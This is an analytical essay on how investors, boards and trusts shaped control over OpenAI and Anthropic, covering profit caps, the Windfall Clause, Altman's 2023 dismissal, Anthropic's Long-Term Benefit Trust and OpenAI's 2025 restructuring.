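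David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, thought the nonprofit had made a bad deal. The nonprofit's own target was $6.08 billion, based on intellectual property valued at $60.8 million. That was 2.2% of the $275 billion, while Microsoft's target was about 15 times larger. OpenAI's expert John Coates, a Harvard law professor, replied that Schizer was repeatedly wrong and had offered some opinions without any quantitative analysis, according to Local News Matters.

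The 2.2% is somewhat misleading on its own, because the nonprofit also owned the residual, which could have been worth far more. Schizer made a stronger point when he said that the annual increases in the cap came at the residual's expense. Nadella defended the terms by saying that Microsoft could have lost everything. That is true, and it helps justify a high cap at the time of investment, but it is a weaker reason for OpenAI to raise the cap later on money Microsoft had already committed.

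Musk testified that capped investments in a nonprofit's subsidiary could serve a charitable mission unless the caps were too high, The Mendocino Voice reported. OpenAI abandoned its caps in October 2025, when every holder received ordinary stock, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

### The Windfall Clause

OpenAI's caps applied to each investor separately. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a limit on a whole firm's profits. An AI firm would promise, well before it had any prospect of enormous profits, to donate part of them for the benefit of humanity.

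The rates work like income tax brackets, except that the brackets depend on the firm's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In the authors' example, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. (All amounts are in 2010 dollars.)

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Donation owed |
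|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | nothing | nothing |

The firm would owe $488.12 billion, just under 10% of its profit. World output is now above $100 trillion, so a firm would owe nothing on at least its first $100 billion of annual profit.

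An investor who has reached OpenAI's cap loses every additional dollar and so has no financial reason to want further growth, whereas a firm under the Windfall Clause always keeps at least half of each additional dollar of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted firms to keep this share so that they would have less reason to avoid the clause and could compete with firms that hadn't signed it. The clause also covers founders' gains, not only investors', and a firm can't weaken it by offering the next investor a higher multiple.

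Signing would have a low expected cost. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed a 1% chance that a firm would reach $5 trillion in profits and a 10% discount rate, and put the expected cost in 2019 at about $649 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. (On the same assumptions, discounting $488 billion a year from 2060 onward back to 2019 gives closer to $1 billion, which is still small for a large technology company.) They argued that the low expected cost also makes the promise lawful, since courts judge a board's decision by what it knew when it decided. They compared the promise to the stock options Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually earned him over $5.3 billion before tax. Facebook was worth about $100 million when it granted them, so the pay would have been absurd if anyone had expected the options to earn that much.

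The low cost of signing is also the main reason to doubt the clause. A promise that costs little in 2019 could cost half a trillion dollars a year by 2060, and by then the firm could afford to contest it in court. O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that firms might escape through loopholes, creative accounting or simply refusing to pay, and that designing effective enforcement would take much more work. They also acknowledged that taxing the profits might be better overall, but thought it would be easier to persuade a few firms than a political majority, and noted that donations could cross borders more easily than tax revenue.

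The windfall clause mainly concerns who gets the money, and a lab could donate generously after releasing a dangerous model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) links the clause to safety with a model of a race in which firms can neglect precautions to improve their chances of winning. If every firm has promised away part of the prize, winning is worth less, so firms have less reason to neglect precautions. The effect depends on how much firms dislike giving the money away. A firm that valued a donated dollar as highly as one it kept would race just as hard. The argument also requires firms to expect that they will have to pay.

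### The November 2023 dismissal

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman as chief executive, and Brockman left as well. The directors relied partly on a report that Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had prepared at other directors' request. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment not conducive to developing safe AGI. In public the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications".

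The board had the legal power to do this, and nearly as much formal control over investors as one could ask for. The nonprofit controlled the for-profit, investors had no vote on the nonprofit's directors, and the board did not need Microsoft's permission. Nadella testified that the decision surprised him, so Microsoft evidently had no advance notice, despite its right to take part in major decisions. The directors could also choose a successor, withhold payouts and, if they judged that OpenAI had reached AGI, end Microsoft's access to later technology.

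But the board could not make anyone stay. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and every other OpenAI employee. By the morning after the dismissal, it had set up a subsidiary to hire them and buy the OpenAI equity of any employee who joined. NDTV's *Satya Nadella Proud Of OpenAI Investment Amid Elon Musk's Lawsuit* reports that one of the co-founders estimated this would have cost about $25 billion. Feldman and colleagues report that about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees (91%) threatened to leave unless Altman returned.

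Many employees also had money at stake. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy shares from them at a valuation of about $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt, so employees who wanted to sell had a reason to want Altman back. Their equity would ordinarily have discouraged them from leaving, because OpenAI would be worth very little without its staff. Microsoft's offer to buy their stakes largely removed that risk. If the estimate of $25 billion is right, the offer averaged $32 million per employee, though holdings surely varied widely.

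Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, testified that Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave much more credible and led the directors to rethink how best to serve the nonprofit's mission, according to Luciano-Adams. Her reasoning shows a weakness in the mission-first duty. If the staff had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a nearly empty company, while the same people continued the same work at Microsoft without the Charter. Directors who cared only about the mission could reasonably conclude they should give in.

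Microsoft also had leverage because it supplied the computing power OpenAI depended on and had probably not yet paid all of its 2023 investment, which was to arrive over several years. Microsoft didn't need to threaten to withhold either one for the directors to consider that it might.

The board reinstated Altman five days after dismissing him. Sutskever voted for his return and testified that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, kept his seat.

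Microsoft also influenced who replaced them. Nadella objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and one of the people he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, later joined the board. He said he had proposed mostly general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". He testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board was free to ignore them. Bret Taylor, who became chairman, said the outgoing directors had formally made the appointments. His account is probably accurate, but most of the staff were on the verge of leaving while those directors negotiated.

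### Whether the structure or the board failed

Some scholars took the episode as evidence that a charity cannot control a business of this value. Feldman and colleagues quote a post on a Columbia Law School blog whose author expected that protecting OpenAI's charitable interests would be "a heroic task in the face of the overwhelming profit-making incentives". They also cite two MIT professors who thought Altman's return left AI in the hands of people who cared most about speed and profit. Feldman and colleagues themselves conclude that OpenAI's public-spirited and commercial goals appear incompatible.

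Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city" and complained that the directors would not tell him which incidents had led to it. He had an obvious interest in the outcome, but his criticism seems fair. The board had a written report with serious allegations but gave OpenAI's largest investor only a single vague phrase. It might have kept more support if it had shared some of the evidence, or waited until employees had sold their shares. Sutskever's reversal also suggests that the directors had not decided beforehand whether to remove Altman even if the company collapsed as a result.

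There is also evidence that charities can own large businesses without such trouble. Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer who testified for OpenAI, found that 92 of the 100 largest American charities had for-profit subsidiaries. Most of the charities he examined had less control over their subsidiaries than OpenAI's nonprofit had over its own. One of his examples was a trust that funds a Pennsylvania school for underprivileged children and owns the much larger Hershey chocolate company. If the structure alone caused the failure, similar cases should be more common.

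Hershey is only a loose comparison, though. If its trust dismissed the chief executive and most of the managers resigned, the trust would still own the factories and the brand. Much of OpenAI's value lay in the skills of a few hundred people whom a rival would gladly hire. Microsoft owned the computers and already had a licence to the technology. OpenAI's nonprofit had more formal control over its subsidiary than most charities have over theirs, but much less control over what made the subsidiary valuable.

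Both explanations are probably partly right, and we can't tell from a single case how much each contributed. A more careful board might have kept Altman out. But a safety commitment isn't very credible if it holds only when directors handle a crisis almost perfectly, and the next board to try this would face the same employees with even more money at stake. The episode was also a partial test, because the directors were removing an executive they distrusted rather than withholding a particular model.

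The cap on returns played no visible part in these events. In November 2023 Microsoft's returns were nowhere near its $92 billion cap, so it had the same interest in OpenAI's survival as an uncapped investor. Its influence came from its computers and its ability to hire OpenAI's staff, and the cap limited neither.

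## 2021 to 2025: money without votes at Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, more than two years before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. One of them, chief executive Dario Amodei, had written most of OpenAI's Charter, TIME reported in May 2024. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had no nonprofit parent and no general cap on returns, but most of the money it raised before 2025 came from investors who could not vote. It also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a separate body with the right to elect a growing share of the company's directors.

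### The first three rounds

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first round, the Series A, in May 2021, according to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*. The investors, whose shares carried votes, included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and a grant-making nonprofit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The investment documents also provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", the forerunner of the LTBT, which would elect its first director in 2023. Investors accept a term like this much more readily before they buy than after.

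In 2022, Anthropic's Series B raised $580 million from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his colleagues. That amount, more than four times what the first round raised, comes from an informal list in the comments on *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 forum post. FTX itself supplied about $500 million. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that Series B shares had no votes, so the new investors had no say over Anthropic's directors.

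In May 2023 Anthropic raised $450 million in a Series C round from investors including Google and the software company Salesforce. When the round closed, Anthropic amended its charter to create the LTBT's special shares and a board seat that Series C and later investors would fill together. The forum post's author later found that some Series C shares carried votes and others didn't, but nothing public showed which investors had which kind.

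### Amazon, Google and the rounds of 2025

Amazon invested $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024. In November 2024 it committed another $4 billion, paying about $1.3 billion that year and the rest in 2025. It made much of this investment through convertible notes. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*, which draws on Anthropic's October 2026 filing, reports that Amazon has no votes, board seat or board observer (someone who may attend meetings without voting), and that its stake is capped at 12%.

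That cap may offer Anthropic less protection than it appears to, because Amazon can waive it. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, Amazon would own 14.7% of Anthropic after the public offering, or 23.8% if it converted all its notes, but had "elected not to waive" an ownership cap. It is also unclear how Amazon could own 14.7% under a 12% cap, though the cap may restrict only conversions or count the shares differently.

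Legal filings in Google's antitrust case showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, could own at most 15%, and had no votes, board seat or board observer. It had invested more than $3 billion and had agreed to lend another $750 million through a convertible note in September 2025.

Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion in September and $350 billion in November, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). The March round raised $3.5 billion, the first $1 billion of it from the venture firm Lightspeed, and the September round (Series F) raised $13 billion. By then Anthropic had raised a total of $33.7 billion, according to Contrary Research's *Anthropic*. In November Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and the chip maker Nvidia up to $10 billion. Under the same deal, Anthropic would buy $30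 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025).

| Investment | Amount | Votes and board seats | Ownership limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, 2021 | $124 million | Votes | None known |
| Series B, 2022 (mostly FTX) | $580 million | No votes | None known |
| Series C, 2023 | $450 million | Votes on some shares; one board seat shared with later investors | None known |
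| Amazon, 2023–25 | $8 billion | No votes, seat or observer | 12%, which Amazon can apparently waive |
| Google, to early 2025 | Over $3 billion | No votes, seat or observer | 15% |
| March 2025 round | $3.5 billion | Shared investor seat; split of voting shares not public | None known |
| Series F, September 2025 | $13 billion | Shared investor seat; split of voting shares not public | None known |
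| Microsoft and Nvidia, November 2025 | Up to $15 billion | Not disclosed at the time | Not disclosed at the time |

### How the trust was meant to work

PBC status lets directors weigh the public interest against profit, but shareholders still choose the directors. Anthropic responded by creating a shareholder with no interest in profit. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) explain the design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. All three advised Anthropic on it as outside lawyers, so they are well informed but hardly neutral.

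The LTBT has five voting trustees, none with a financial stake in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Serving trustees elect later ones, but must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms, so one who falls out with the others can lose the seat within a year.

The trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, with almost no claim on profits. These shares entitle them to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors and to get advance notice of certain major actions. For example, AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* mentions five days' notice before a sale or transfer of shares with at least half the votes. A right to notice is weaker than a veto, but it gives the trustees a little time to replace directors or object in public.

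Trustees may also ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. A trustee who suspected Anthropic of neglecting a safety test would therefore depend partly on its cooperation to find out.

The trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, two from July 2024 and three from November 2024. It was due to gain the third seat eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, or on 24 May 2027 if that came sooner. Money from Amazon and Google helped Anthropic reach $6 billion well before the 2027 deadline. The design was clever in this respect, because raising money quickly also brought forward the date when investors and founders would lose the right to choose most of the board.

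The trustees used this power slowly. They were supposed to elect their first director in the autumn of 2023, but Anthropic did not announce their choice, Jay Kreps of the data company Confluent, until May 2024. Two trustees had left by then: Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the US government's AI Safety Institute. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, another forum post, describes them as the trust's two AI safety experts and complains that nobody had replaced either of them by 31 May. The trustees later added Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, to the trust, and in May 2025 elected Netflix's co-founder Reed Hastings to the board. At the end of 2025, more than a year after gaining the right to elect three of the board's five directors, they had elected only two.

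After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Israel also reassured worried investors and customers that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. Directors elected by the trust owe duties to Anthropic's stockholders, as all its other directors do, so they probably could not do anything as drastic. But if the trust's directors face much the same duties and incentives as the rest of the board, the public benefits less from having the trust choose them.

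### How stockholders could change the trust

Anthropic describes the LTBT as an experiment and wanted a way to fix mistakes. According to Morley and colleagues, there were three routes to a material change:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree to it.
- The trustees and the directors could agree to it, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could impose it without the trustees' consent.

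Anthropic called the last route a "failsafe" and didn't publish the size of the supermajority. AI Lab Watch obtained the company's certificate of incorporation from the State of Delaware in 2024 and found the thresholds. Stockholders could meet them in either of two ways:

| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| By separate groups, all of which must agree | A majority of the founders' voting common shares, of Series A and of other voting preferred shares | 75% of the founders' voting common shares, 50% of Series A and 75% of other voting preferred shares |
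| By a single count | 75% of all votes | 85% of all votes |

Neither method counts non-voting preferred shares or the trust's own Class T shares. So Israel could truthfully say that Amazon and Google couldn't help to overturn the trust. But excluding those shares also gives everyone else's votes more weight. If non-voting shares make up 40% of the company, an 85% supermajority of the votes requires only 51% of all shares, and holders of just over 9% of all shares can block a change. The founders probably held more than that, enough to block a change by either method.

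The certificate also required at least 75% of the board, or four of five directors, to approve the amendment. When the trust could elect only one director, the other four could approve a change without that director. Once it had elected three, at least two of them would have to agree, and the trustees could remove any director who seemed ready to give in. The full design is therefore fairly robust against a change to the certificate, but it depends on the trustees filling their seats. At the end of 2025 the board had only two trust-elected directors, so the other three would have needed just one of them to approve a change.

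Outsiders could not check whether there was an easier way around the trust. Anthropic had not published the Trust Agreement, which sets the trustees' duties and has amendment rules of its own. It also had not published a list of who held the voting shares, so outsiders could not tell how hard it would be to assemble 85%. The forum post asked Anthropic to publish the agreement, or at least let an independent reader examine it under a confidentiality agreement.

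Some of the early suspicion was probably excessive. The Trust Agreement lets the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, enforce the trust. AI Lab Watch initially thought this might give them a simple way to subvert it. In a later comment, its author reported being told that such a clause is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break their own rules. The author also came to think the voting thresholds "super reasonable". Someone has to be able to enforce a trust that has no named beneficiaries. Still, Morley and colleagues list only the company and its investors as enforcers, not anyone from the public the trust is meant to protect.

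### What happened when FTX's shares changed hands

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its Anthropic shares passed to the managers of its bankruptcy, whose job was to raise cash for creditors. They had no reason to care whether a buyer would be a good part-owner of an AI lab. The sale was a natural test of non-voting shares because Anthropic had chosen FTX as an investor but would not choose the buyers in the same way.

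With the court's approval, the managers sold the stake in two parts in 2024. The first sale, of about two-thirds of the shares, raised $884 million, and the second, later in the year, raised about $452 million. Together they brought FTX's creditors more than two and a half times what FTX had paid. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the stake at roughly 8% of the company, but gives $884 million as the price of the whole stake.

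The largest buyer in the first sale, at about $500 million, was a company owned by Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund of Abu Dhabi. CNBC had reported in March 2024 that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, and that its founders could challenge prospective buyers. So Anthropic apparently had some influence over who bought the shares, but a state-owned Gulf company still became a substantial shareholder more than a year before Amodei's memo about Gulf money.

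The voting terms survived the first sale, after which Israel was still saying, in May 2024, that Series B holders had no votes. The restriction was attached to the shares, so it applied to the buyers even though FTX, which had originally accepted it, was bankrupt. If FTX had merely promised to stay out of Anthropic's affairs, the buyers might have been free to ignore that promise.

If FTX's 8% stake had carried votes, it could have mattered a lot under the rules for amending the trust. One way of amending it required three consents, including one from a majority of the voting preferred shares other than Series A. Series B raised $580 million, mostly from FTX. Series C raised $450 million, and some of its shares had no votes. Series B holders with votes would therefore probably have controlled that consent in 2023, and a sale of FTX's shares in bankruptcy could then have given that control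 to strangers.

The test was fairly gentle, since the sellers wanted cash, the buyers presumably wanted a good return, and nobody was trying to make Anthropic release a model. The result also depends on the terms of the particular shares. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that, under the share structure in Anthropic's 2026 filing, strategic partners' non-voting shares generally become voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

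### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

In July 2025 WIRED published a leaked memo in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from Gulf states, including the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and argued that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without access to it. He accepted that the investments would probably enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about it, but he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

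Amodei had publicly opposed letting authoritarian governments gain control of advanced AI, so he needed to explain why this was different. He distinguished between money and machines. A government with huge data centres on its territory could seize them or use them for military advantage, whereas a purely financial investor would own some shares and receive some profits. He continued to oppose building large training clusters in the region. The distinction seems reasonable, but it holds only while the investors stay passive.​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​

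Amodei himself saw why they might not. Investors who can offer money in future rounds gain some soft power, he wrote, and Anthropic might later find it harder to refuse their requests. He also worried that the largest investments might require concessions. His solution was to find out how much money Anthropic could raise without making any, and to hold firm if investors asked for more.

This is an admission that an investor can have influence without votes. It also leaves the safeguard entirely to Anthropic's management, which would have to refuse the money when it most wanted it. Amodei's argument for the investment makes refusal less likely, because if Anthropic needs Gulf capital to stay at the frontier in 2025, it will probably need the next instalment too.

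Anthropic has taken money from Gulf funds. The Qatar Investment Authority joined its September 2025 round, and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, lists the Abu Dhabi fund MGX among the investors in a 2026 round. There is no public sign that either Gulf fund received anything beyond its shares.

### Influence without votes

Non-voting shares protect Anthropic against some dangers. Amazon and Google can't elect a director, dismiss Amodei or vote to dissolve the trust, however many non-voting shares they buy. When TIME asked about the two companies in 2024, Amodei called their investments and Microsoft's deal with OpenAI "worlds apart". Anthropic also had two large backers that competed with each other, whereas OpenAI had depended on one.

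But Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's directors either, and it still had a great deal of influence in November 2023. Denying Amazon and Google votes does not by itself rule out similar influence over Anthropic.

By the end of 2025, Anthropic depended heavily on its suppliers. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) found that 47% of that year's sales, about $2.16 billion, went through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, which kept roughly 16 cents of each dollar. Anthropic also had $54.6 billion in computing commitments it could not cancel, about twelve times its revenue for the year.

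These ties make the commitment problem harder for Anthropic. If its board held back a model that had failed a safety test, the company would still have to pay its computing bills. The most likely investors in its next round would include Amazon and Google, which would both rather have the new model to sell. Neither would need to make a threat to influence the board, as was true of Microsoft in 2023.

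Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told TIME something similar. He thought Anthropic's overwhelming priority was to keep up at the frontier, and that when its money ran short, the board would feel obliged to consider a partnership with a big technology company or some other "potential poison pill". He considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, but thought no corporate structure was adequate for governing AGI.

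Amodei replied that Anthropic could compete with richer rivals by doing "more with less", and that innovative companies would eventually attract resources. He was partly right. Anthropic did attract investors, and Fortune reported in 2025 that it was growing very fast while spending far less than some rivals. But it still took on large commitments. In August 2025 it told investors that revenue could reach $26 billion in 2026 and $70 billion in 2028. These forecasts are not binding, but a long pause would make them much harder to meet.

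Anthropic says in its prospectus that its cloud partnerships let it reach customers faster than it could alone, but that relying on so few partners could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute". Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, so this doesn't show that Amazon or Google has ever threatened to cut Anthropic off. Cutting it off would also be expensive for them. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holdings in a single quarter, and Amazon has built a data centre campus, Rainier, specifically for Anthropic's models.

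No public evidence up to the end of 2025 shows that either company changed one of Anthropic's safety decisions. That is mildly reassuring, but such influence would be hard to detect, especially where commitments leave room for judgment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and Anthropic scored highest, with 34%. The paper also found that vague wording across the industry made it difficult to tell whether companies had kept their commitments. With wording that vague, a board could shorten a round of testing to please a supplier without clearly breaking any promise.

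Suppliers can also tie payments to what they want a lab to do. By the time of the 2026 filing, Amazon had agreed to provide up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, each conditional on Anthropic reaching a set level of computing capacity. Under terms like these, deciding to expand more slowly could delay billions of dollars in funding, even though Amazon would still have no vote.

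## 2024 and 2025: investors make OpenAI's money depend on a new structure

In October 2024 and March 2025, OpenAI's investors agreed to funding terms that could cost the company billions of dollars if it kept its capped-profit structure. These terms tied their money to who would control OpenAI and who would collect its profits, whereas Amazon later tied its payments to Anthropic's computing capacity.

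### Two rounds with deadlines

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in a round led by Thrive Capital. The investors valued the company at $157 billion, according to TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI’s growth raises questions about charitable compliance*. News outlets reported at the time that the investors could convert their money into debt if OpenAI didn't become a more conventional for-profit company within two years.

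OpenAI would then have owed them $6.6 billion. Its revenue in 2024 was $3.7 billion, according to The Deep Dive (2026), and it was losing money. It could have repaid the debt only by raising more money, probably from investors who wanted the same change.

In March 2025 OpenAI announced a much larger round of up to $40 billion, at a valuation of $300 billion. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, would provide $30 billion and find other investors for the rest. About $10 billion was due in April and the remainder around the end of the year. SoftBank disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December 2025. In October SoftBank reportedly approved its remaining $22.5 billion, still on the condition that OpenAI finish restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

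OpenAI needed the money. The Deep Dive, drawing on leaked accounts that the Financial Times verified, puts OpenAI's 2025 operating loss at $20.92 billion, slightly less than SoftBank's last instalment. But SoftBank would also have lost by withholding the instalment. OpenAI's valuation had reached $500 billion by October, so the shares SoftBank was buying were worth about two-thirds more than the March price it was paying. SoftBank's threat to cut the round was probably weaker by then than in March, though SoftBank could still have used it to ask for better terms.

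Few of OpenAI's promises to the public have had a deadline and a known price for missing it, as these promises to investors did.

### The first plan and its opponents

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a PBC in which the nonprofit would own shares. OpenAI argued that investors putting in this much money needed conventional equity and a simpler structure. But the plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review on 9 October, a week after the first round closed. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

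Former employees and civil society groups asked Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, to intervene. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, helped organise the Not For Private Gain letters, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. The campaign argued that control over how OpenAI developed AGI was central to its charitable purpose, so no payment could make up for losing it. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California civic groups, wanted the nonprofit's assets to stay with an independent charity.

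OpenAI's opponents could point to its 2016 application for tax exemption, which said that it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment". That does not prove wrongdoing. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who specialises in nonprofits, said in the TRT World article that a charity's plans can change as long as it reports the changes, and that OpenAI had done so.

In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the part of its plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It would still create a PBC, but the nonprofit would choose its directors. Jennings's office credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. EyesOnOpenAI calls itself one of the driving forces behind California's investigation (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). The attorneys general probably mattered most, because they could have asked a court to block the transaction.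 SoftBank's deadline strengthened their position, because even an unsuccessful lawsuit could have delayed the restructuring into 2026 and put half of the round at risk.

SoftBank went ahead even though the nonprofit kept control, which suggests it cared more about getting ordinary shares without caps than about removing the nonprofit's board. Investors had also seen in November 2023 how little that board could do when the staff and Microsoft opposed it.

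### What each side received

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI gives the stakes as follows, with values here based on a total of $500 billion:

| Holder | Stake | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

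All of them hold the same type of ordinary stock, with no cap on returns. Only the foundation also holds Class N shares, which let it appoint all of the company's directors and replace them at any time. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) describes the power to appoint directors as "sole", but not the power to remove them. Other stockholders may therefore have some power to remove a director, though the foundation would choose the replacement.

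The foundation also received a warrant, a right to acquire more shares later at a set price. If OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the foundation gets additional shares, and the number increases the further the price exceeds that level. OpenAI calls the additional equity "significant" but doesn't give an amount.

Microsoft lost its exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. But it keeps access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any AGI that an independent panel has verified, Fortune (2025) reported. So until at least 2032, the nonprofit's board can no longer cut Microsoft off by declaring that OpenAI has reached AGI.

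### The nonprofit's claim before and after

Under the 2023 terms, the nonprofit would have received about $6 billion of the first $275 billion, the amount needed to meet everyone's targets, and everything beyond it. The foundation now gets 26% of any payout, starting with the first dollar. The table compares the two arrangements, leaving out the warrant and any shares OpenAI sells later.

| Total OpenAI pays out | Nonprofit under the 2023 terms | Foundation with 26% |
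|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | At most $6 billion | $65 billion |
| $10 trillion | About $9.7 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

If the total is $250 billion, the foundation gets at least ten times as much as it would have under the old arrangement. If the total is $10 trillion, it gets about a quarter as much. The two arrangements pay the foundation the same amount when the total is about $363 billion.

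This comparison overstates what the nonprofit would have received under the old terms, because the caps were due to rise by 20% a year from 2025 and later investors would also have had claims. If nothing had been paid out, 15 annual increases would have raised the targets to a total of about $4.2 trillion. The nonprofit would then have received about $5.9 trillion of the $10 trillion, still more than twice what 26% would bring. It would have received the same amount under either arrangement if the total value had been about $5.6 trillion.

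The warrant may make up some of the difference. If OpenAI measures the tenfold rise from its $500 billion valuation and issues no more shares, the warrant starts to pay when the company is worth more than $5 trillion, close to the point where the old terms would have become better for the nonprofit. But to match the old terms at $10 trillion, the warrant would have to raise the foundation's stake from 26% to about 59%.

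Whether the exchange was fair depends largely on how likely one thinks payouts of several trillion dollars are. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the transaction, and Bonta agreed not to object, on the basis that it was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. An ordinary charity would be sensible to trade a remote chance of trillions for a large stake now, but OpenAI had adopted the caps for the case in which AGI brings enormous profits. In that case, most of those profits will now go to OpenAI's other stockholders.

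### The attorneys general's conditions

Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring if OpenAI accepted a series of conditions. The most important for safety were:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and even halt a model's release when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
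- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, stays off the company's board. He may attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- Within a year, a second foundation director must also serve only on the foundation's board.
- The foundation gets access to the company's research, models and staff.

Under California's memorandum, the company must also give the safety committee a contractual "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. It must provide, free of charge, the staff and resources the foundation reasonably needs, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

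The foundation must approve any sale of the company, any change to its stated mission, and most new shares that carry votes for directors. These approval rights resemble venture investors' protective provisions, but they belong to a charity, which can use them to stop investors from changing the company's purpose.

However, the foundation's board can give up its Class N shares, and with them its control. It must give Bonta's office 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material reduction in the foundation's rights. Bonta can't veto these decisions, but he would have three weeks to examine them and go to court.

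Only a few parties can enforce these terms. The memorandum applies only to OpenAI and California's attorney general, and neither can end it alone. San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes under it. Obsolete reports that both attorneys general reserved the right to ask a court to intervene. The foundation can replace the company's directors or enforce its contractual rights, but most of the foundation's directors also run the company. The memorandum gives former staff, civil society groups and the public no right to sue over a breach, so they have to persuade an elected official to act.

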